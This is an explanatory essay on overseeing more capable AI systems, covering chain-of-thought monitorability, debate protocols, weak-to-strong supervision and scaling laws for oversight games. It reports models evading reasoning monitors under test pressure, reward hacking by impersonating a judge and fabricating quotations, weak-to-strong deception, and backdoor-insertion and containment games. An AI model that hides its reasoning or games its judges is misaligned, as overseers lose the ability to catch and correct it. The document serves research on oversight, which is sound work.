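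Even a correct warning has limited value to someone who can't act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated over a used car. The seller knew the transmission was failing and had instructions to hide it. A very small model acted as a monitor, reading the seller's reasoning and messages and warning the buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers walked away more often with the monitor in place, but less capable buyers often accepted exploitative deals even after a warning.

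### Reasoning that reveals less

In 2025, the written reasoning of leading models seemed fairly informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both, although the method does not test models that are trying to evade monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called the opportunity to monitor reasoning new and fragile, partly because changes in training might remove it. In March 2026, OpenAI still found that models struggled to control their reasoning text, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

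By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was easier to steer than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers pushed it to do so. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

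The decline also appeared when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. The system card compares monitors that saw the reasoning, the actions, or both. Those that saw the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, but they did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap between the two models mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the evaluations.

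Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time without written reasoning. That figure had doubled roughly every year and stood at just over three minutes for GPT-5.5. The paper's median projection was that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. The system card reports that AISI has already measured 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used only mathematics problems, so its results are not directly comparable with the paper's, but the increase is much larger than a yearly doubling would produce.

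A model's written reasoning can be uninformative to an overseer even when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which monitors sometimes failed under this condition. This weakens the common reassurance that difficult tasks still force a model to reason in writing. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning within unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

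### Who controls access to the reasoning

Much of what an overseer can see depends on the developer's choices. In 2025, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI researchers later linked the decline in transparency between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra partly to efforts to save computation. A customer's overseer has no say in these choices, although they affect how much she can learn from the logs.

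Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. The system card adds that Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 as a comparison when measuring how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

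*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. This information would help an overseer decide how far to trust the reasoning she reads. To check a particular decision, she would still need the reasoning itself, the logs and, for some failures, a second run.

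## How a less capable judge can check a more capable system

Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one. She confirms that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. This takes a few minutes, however long the puzzle took to solve. The difference in effort can be far larger for formal proofs, which mathematicians write in a language strict enough for a computer to check. Finding such a proof may take years, but a fairly simple program can verify every line. The weak-monitor view starts from tasks like these.

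A check of this kind settles only the claim it tests. A finished grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one, and ruling out every other solution can be as hard as solving the puzzle. A verified proof establishes the statement the mathematician wrote down, which may differ from the one she meant. Much of an AI agent's work has no complete set of rules to check against. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of the board game Go. A person shown a champion-level program's move can't judge it unless she plays about as well as the program.

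A rival solver can help the judge check some of these claims. If she doubts that the sudoku has only one solution, the rival may be able to show her another, and she can check both grids in minutes. If he doesn't find one, her confidence that the solution is unique should depend on how good he is and how hard he looked.

### Two systems and one judge

Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge who may know much less than they do:

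1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

Suppose a judge asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of her passport or heard of the expedited service, but she can weigh each point once a system raises it. The exchange continues until one system has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

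Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If they are, systems that learn to win debates should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate. An overseer who wants a debate about a live agent's next command has to hold it at that moment.

Debates can be short because the systems pursue one line of dispute instead of every argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a disagreement about a large code change. The reviewing system claims one function returns the wrong value. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewing system disputes a call to a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the production environment runs a different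 version. A judge can look up which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

*Recursive decomposition* means breaking a hard question into easier ones, then breaking those down in turn. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to two other methods of this type. In *factored cognition*, a person splits a task into pieces small enough to solve. In *amplification*, a person splits a question, an AI system answers the parts, the person combines the answers, and the system trains on the result. Both methods normally rely on a person for useful sub-questions. In debate, the opponent looks for the weak point, which helps a judge who wouldn't know where to look.

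### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues support the method with a result from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and whatever the systems have said, then outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". The judge can settle harder questions as the systems take more turns.

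| Who speaks | The statement is true if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice | she has an x for which H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | she has an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1, whatever y Bob chooses | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | Alice can win whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

Checking a sudoku belongs in the second row. *PSPACE* contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows polynomially, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by both systems produces the right answer. The proof is short because any PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row, which is a textbook result.

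Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes between 1 and 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four for 1–8, which is right, and three for 9–16, which is one too many. Bob disputes the count for 9–16. Alice splits it into one prime for 9–12 and two for 13–16, and Bob disputes the count for 13–16. After two more splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. For a range of about a billion, she would need 30 additions and would still check only one number.

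Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits a judge has to read in a debate. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. With about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. In general, she reads at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, plus three.

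These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. Both systems must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. They must also compete, because colluding systems could leave each other's lies unchallenged. The theorem assumes that the judge applies her rule without mistakes and that the rule suits the problem, so it doesn't establish that any particular engineer is a good enough judge. Any evidence that the systems reveal must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin, which is the problem Xu found with a single record of an agent's behaviour. They call the complexity results analogies, and treat the performance of real judges as a question for experiments.

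### Arguments that nobody can refute

Bob can always find Alice's false half in the prime-counting debate because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, a dishonest system can hide a flaw that neither side can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can learn from a fast test that x has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can identify it only by factoring x, which is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty. If he guesses wrong, he attacks a true claim and loses.

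Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. In the example, the judge could run the fast test herself, but she may have no such shortcut in a dispute over a large program. An earlier remedy requires Alice to write out her whole argument in a form people can check, which gives up most of the efficiency of debate. For a code change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works.

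Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on whether she gets the direction right and on how large Bob's error is.

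If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system can identify it, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by at most one point, so she gains very little by hiding it.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small ρ. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If a claim fails whenever any one of ten sub-claims fails, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each could add up to a 50% chance of error overall.

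The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from obfuscated ones. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so Alice must use only a few. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a definition of stability that caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

A newer protocol lets Bob object directly to a fragile argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 50 do, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error. If she says that 66 do, but most of the 99 do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance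 of catching her by checking one at random.

Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both systems on each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average. But each added level makes a lie harder to expose. With a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, a single run exposes the lie one time in 64, and Bob needs about 190 runs for a 95% chance of exposing it. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

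### Knowing more and thinking better

To test these ideas, researchers need a judge who is less capable than the system but whose mistakes they can recognise. In 2021, Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which non-experts oversee a model that is better than they are at a task but worse than experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified oversight experiment that used known answers instead of experts to judge the results. Two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, which they could question as they liked. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other had five minutes per question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage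 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. These figures exclude one person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. The results show that a weaker overseer can get useful information from an unreliable system, but the experiment did not include a second system arguing against the first.

In the reading task, the participants mainly lacked time to read the story. In the first debate experiment, the judge was even more directly short of information. Irving and colleagues explain that existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge instead of debaters that thought better. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier. One program always told the truth and the other always lied. With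 six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Later experiments hid text from the judge instead of pixels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews work by Khan and others (2024) in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, which suggests that debate had helped partly by passing evidence to the judge. Kenton and others (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

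Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline, because in many experiments the adviser has to defend an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. That is a good reason not to rely on one capable adviser, but a method can do better than consultancy without being very useful.

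### Tests with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned a position to defend. The last column compares debate with a version in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

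| Task | Stronger model and judge | Share of problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
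| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, judges mostly stopped accepting wrong solutions. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since Qwen3-4B was further behind its debater than Qwen3.5-35B was, yet gained nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results fit the idea that judges must be able to do some checking of their own.

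People have also judged debates that involve no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The experimenters led about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser replaced the debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

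This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the data with several judges per debate and found that a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve it further. Confident participants were also right more often. Among participants who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

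Debate had mixed results with AI judges. When the judges started without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of significance by the usual standard, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debaters who are much more capable than the judge thus have more to offer, but the judge may be unable to use it.

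For very weak judges, a less adversarial format than debate may work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, which worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. A consensus is easier to check than a dispute, but it offers little protection if both advisers make the same mistake.

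### Training against a weak judge

Judging is harder when the verdicts are used to train the system, because the system can learn the judge's weaknesses over many rounds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

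Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training and risk continuing after accuracy starts to fall.

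Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic now fabricated quotations, and the judge often believed them. When the first system could reply to the critic, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found that such replies made no difference, but they didn't train their models on the verdicts.

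The critic had to be restricted for any of this to work. In early runs, it learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words, which solved the problem but left less room to explain subtle errors. They expect systems to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Checking was also harder than it needed to be because only the final answer counted. A judge who found a mistake in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem herself to learn whether the answer was wrong.

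### What the judge must still control

In the successful experiments, researchers acted on the judge's behalf by choosing the critic, setting the word limits and deciding how many rounds to hold. A junior engineer may not have that control. Such rules can matter as much as the judge's ability. In the digit experiment, the liar normally had to commit to one false answer in advance. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. An overseer who has to accept whatever format the agent's vendor offers may lose a similar amount of accuracy without knowing it.

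Before anyone relies on debate, Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. An organisation can measure the critic's advantage only on examples whose answers it already knows, such as old incidents or bugs it planted itself. Good results there may not carry over to questions about strategy or values, where an organisation has few such examples and persuasive errors may be harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues identify this transfer as the most critical open question about their method.

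The judge's verdict must also have consequences. Kenton and colleagues instructed the first system to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction because it was apparently easier to win by convincing the judge of a correct answer. Under its standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. In both cases, the reward tied to the verdict influenced behavior more than the instructions did.

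When an agent is already at work, a verdict matters only if the agent has to wait for it. Debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran to as many as 600 words, which would take a person two or three minutes to read. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so the engineer would need the authority to hold certain commands until she has ruled on them. A single critique, which gave most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' tests, would shorten the wait.

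## How supervision weakens as the capability gap grows

Debate helps a judge who can do some of the checking herself, but checking becomes harder as the agents improve. A junior engineer who supervises a coding agent may get a much better one next year, while her knowledge and working hours stay about the same. According to the parity view, her supervision will eventually fail, however carefully her employer designs the checks. The best theoretical support for this view comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves.

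### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, asked in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) how many responses a regulator, such as a thermostat or a person, needs to keep a system within acceptable limits. He used *variety* to mean the number of different states or moves available.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A disturbance sets the dial to one of them. The overseer sees where it points and then either leaves it alone or turns it by four positions. If she leaves 0 to 3 alone and turns 4 to 7 back by four, the dial always ends up between 0 and 3, so she has reduced eight possible outcomes to four.

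No strategy can do better with two responses. Each response, applied to different starting positions, leads to different final positions. With two responses for eight disturbances, she must use at least one of them for four or more disturbances, and these lead to at least four outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

She would need eight responses to bring the dial back to 0 every time, and she would need to tell all eight positions apart. If she could see only whether the dial was above 3, she would use at most two responses under any fixed rule, however many she had.

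An engineer monitoring an AI agent can typically approve or reject its actions, or halt it. A more capable agent can find more ways to pursue its goal, so it can also go wrong in more ways. If each kind of problem needs its own remedy, the engineer will eventually face problems she has no remedy for. This is the most persuasive form of the parity view, because it applies even to an agent that isn't trying to escape her control.

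Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses available, and the overseer doesn't have to supply them all herself. Ashby wrote in 1958 that a team of *n* people might handle perhaps *n* times as much variety as one person, if somebody organised it efficiently. This supports the institutional view at least as well as the parity view. Her employer can also reduce the number of disturbances she has to handle. An agent with a read-only access token, for example, can't use it to delete, overwrite or corrupt anything, so she doesn't need a way to respond to those actions.

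*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists requisite variety as one of its conditions for being in control. The controller must have an appropriate action for every plausible situation, but not for every possible one, since no controller could meet that standard. Being in control also can't mean actively controlling every component all the time. The paper also distinguishes being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. For example, an engineer may have little control over how an agent restructures a program but still be able to ensure that no customer records are lost.

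### A stop that is safe in every case

Ashby's bound assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. If the dial has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any position, the overseer needs only that button, even if the dial has eight million positions and she can't see where it points.

Some AI agents have the equivalent of a reset button. If an agent works on a disposable copy of the company's files and can reach nothing else, the engineer can halt it and discard the copy, whatever it was about to do. She can prevent harm even if the agent is far more capable than she is, so the law doesn't establish that every overseer must match the system she oversees.

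Stopping an agent can also sometimes cause harm. If an engineer halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. Whether she should halt it, let it finish or reverse its work depends on how far it has got. An agent that balances a power grid is even harder to stop, because people depend on it from minute to minute. Stopping also doesn't help if the damage is complete before the stop takes effect, as it was at PocketOS. In all these cases the right response varies with the situation, so Ashby's bound applies again.

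Even if stopping a run is perfectly safe, the overseer has to know which runs to stop, and she may not be able to tell from their records.

### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not control superintelligent AI systems built with current methods. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

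He argues, in part, that control is adversarial, which would put people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. He adds that competition pushes companies to delegate more and weakens their controls. He also argues that human control would mean little even over a system with the right aims, because people and the system would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought.

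One analogy, described by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her rapidly growing company. If she thinks about a decision for ten minutes, her staff wait more than eight hours. If she sleeps for eight hours, nearly two and a half weeks pass for them. The company develops well-meaning bureaucratic ways to work around her so that it can run in real time. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

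The slow executive is an extreme version of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager. She keeps her formal authority, but she is almost never informed about a decision before somebody has to make it.

Speed and judgment are separate problems. An executive who was as wise as her staff but slower would hold them up, and waiting for her would solve that problem completely. Waiting wouldn't help an overseer who couldn't understand the proposal however long she had.

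Compulsory waiting also slows faster agents proportionally more. Suppose one agent needs 50 hours for a task and another needs one hour, so the second is 50 times as fast. If both must also wait ten hours for approval, they take 60 hours and 11 hours, and the second is only about five and a half times as fast. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation, where mandatory authorisation delays disproportionately reduced the advantage of more intelligent agents because those agents otherwise spent little time on unproductive search. The paper concludes that restricting what an AI system controls matters more for safety than restricting how intelligent it is.

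The same arithmetic helps explain why Aguirre expects the delays not to last. The faster agent spends ten of its 11 hours waiting, compared with ten of 60 for the slower one, so the company gains much more by removing the approval step for the faster agent. The simulation paper argues that even a system able to manipulate people would need to pass institutional and technical checkpoints before it gained decisive control. This is reassuring only if the overseer's employer can't quietly remove those checkpoints to save time.

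Aguirre concedes that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. But he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. His argument is about superintelligence, so it applies less strongly to a coding agent that outperforms a junior engineer at some tasks and waits for her approval on the dangerous ones.

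### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

An overseer who can't check every action might try to train the agent to behave well without her. Some of her judgments will be wrong, however, and the agent may learn her mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one, the student, in place of the superhuman system:

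1. They trained the small model on correct answers.
2. The small model answered new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained the student on those answers, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the comparison copy − supervisor's accuracy)

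For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the comparison copy 80%, PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%.

In the 2023 OpenAI paper "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", strong models trained on a weaker model's answers regularly outperformed that weaker supervisor. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the supervisor's. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 could already do most of these tasks, and the supervisor's answers mainly showed it which task to do.

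A wide capability gap did little damage on some tasks but made supervision nearly useless on others. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the performance gap from the same supervisor, and students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap.

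Burns and colleagues also point out two differences between their experiment and the future problem. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing related to these tasks, while a superhuman system may have abilities that no human text describes. A person's mistakes may also be easier for future systems to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

PGR is an average, so it doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave students conflicting goals, such as being helpful and harmless, and looked for misbehaviour on questions that the student understood and the supervisor did not. They found that a student could behave well where its supervisor was knowledgeable and misbehave where the supervisor was not, which they called *weak-to-strong deception*. The problem tended to grow with the capability gap. Adding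 a model of intermediate ability between supervisor and student reduced it somewhat.

"Deception" here describes where the errors fall and doesn't establish that a model meant to mislead anyone. The pattern is bad for an overseer whatever its cause, because if she tests the agent on questions she can answer, she will see its best behaviour.

Supervision also depends on whether the supervisor and the model it supervises know different things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that student models gained more from a weak supervisor whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, which makes it riskier to rely on one capable model to catch another's errors.

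### Rating overseers and their adversaries

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change with the capability gap. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an adversary, and they rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, then

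probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the AI she monitors has a 50% chance of succeeding. Her chance falls to 24% if she is rated 200 points lower and to 9% if she is rated 400 points lower.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary in each game. Engels and colleagues also used each model's rating from Chatbot Arena as a rough measure of its general intelligence. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

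They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below a certain level, a model can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, they modelled skill as rising in a straight line with general ability. Once a model plays as well as the game allows, further ability adds nothing. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. A simple counting game showed all three phases, with some deviations among the less capable models.

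The four oversight games differed in how much general ability helped each side.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, adversaries don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, identify one hidden opponent by discussion and vote | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
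| Backdoor Code | Audit a program for a hidden malicious change | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a role-played crisis | Overseers improve, adversaries mostly don't | 9.4% |

At this gap, Debate is hardly better than guessing, which would make the judge right half the time, even though its result looks much better than the others. The results for Debate also varied by question set, and on one of the four, more general ability helped neither side much.

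The capability gap is not the only reason the other three percentages are low. Some games are harder for the overseer than others even when both sides have the same general ability. The figures also depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models Engels and colleagues tested. The team's blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so with a 400-point gap at least one of the two players lies outside that range.

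In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest adversaries did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The estimate that overseers would succeed only 10.0% of the time at a 400-point gap assumes that adversaries keep improving at the same steep rate. More capable adversaries did better mainly because they produced working changes more often. Their working changes were no more likely to escape the audit than those of weaker adversaries. This source of improvement may run out as the share of attempts that produce a working change approaches 100%.

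Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods that give overseers an advantage at equal ability and in which added ability helps overseers more than adversaries. This is a qualified version of the weak-monitor view. A well-designed check can make up for some of the gap, but on these estimates the chance of success generally falls as the gap grows. According to the blog post, that chance quickly approaches zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points in these games, except in Debate, where it should settle near 50% because the judge can always guess.

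### A chain of overseers

Those estimates are already based on the most favourable number of steps in *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and have it oversee one that is stronger still, so the method works only if every step succeeds.

Suppose that 100 extra points of general ability add 100 points of skill at a game, for both overseers and adversaries. The final adversary is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, but equal to it in the game. In the paper's terms, the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. This game strongly favours overseers, because an overseer would be 400 points more skilled at it than an adversary of equal general ability.

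If people divide the climb into *n* equal steps, each adversary has 400/*n* more points of general ability than its overseer. The overseer's advantage in the game is 400 − 400/*n* points at every step. With two steps, that advantage is 200 points, which gives the overseer a 76% chance of winning at each step and about a 58% chance (0.76 × 0.76) of winning at both.

| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds | The same chain in a neutral game |
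|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82% | 56% | 3% |

Adding a second step helps because each overseer faces an easier opponent. A third makes each contest easier still, but it also adds another chance to fail, so the overall result is slightly worse than with two. With ten steps, the chain would succeed only about 31% of the time.

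The last column applies the same calculation to a game that favours neither side at equal ability, so the domain gap is also 400. Every overseer is at a disadvantage against the model above it, and adding steps makes the chain more likely to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. Nested oversight therefore helps only when overseers already have an advantage.

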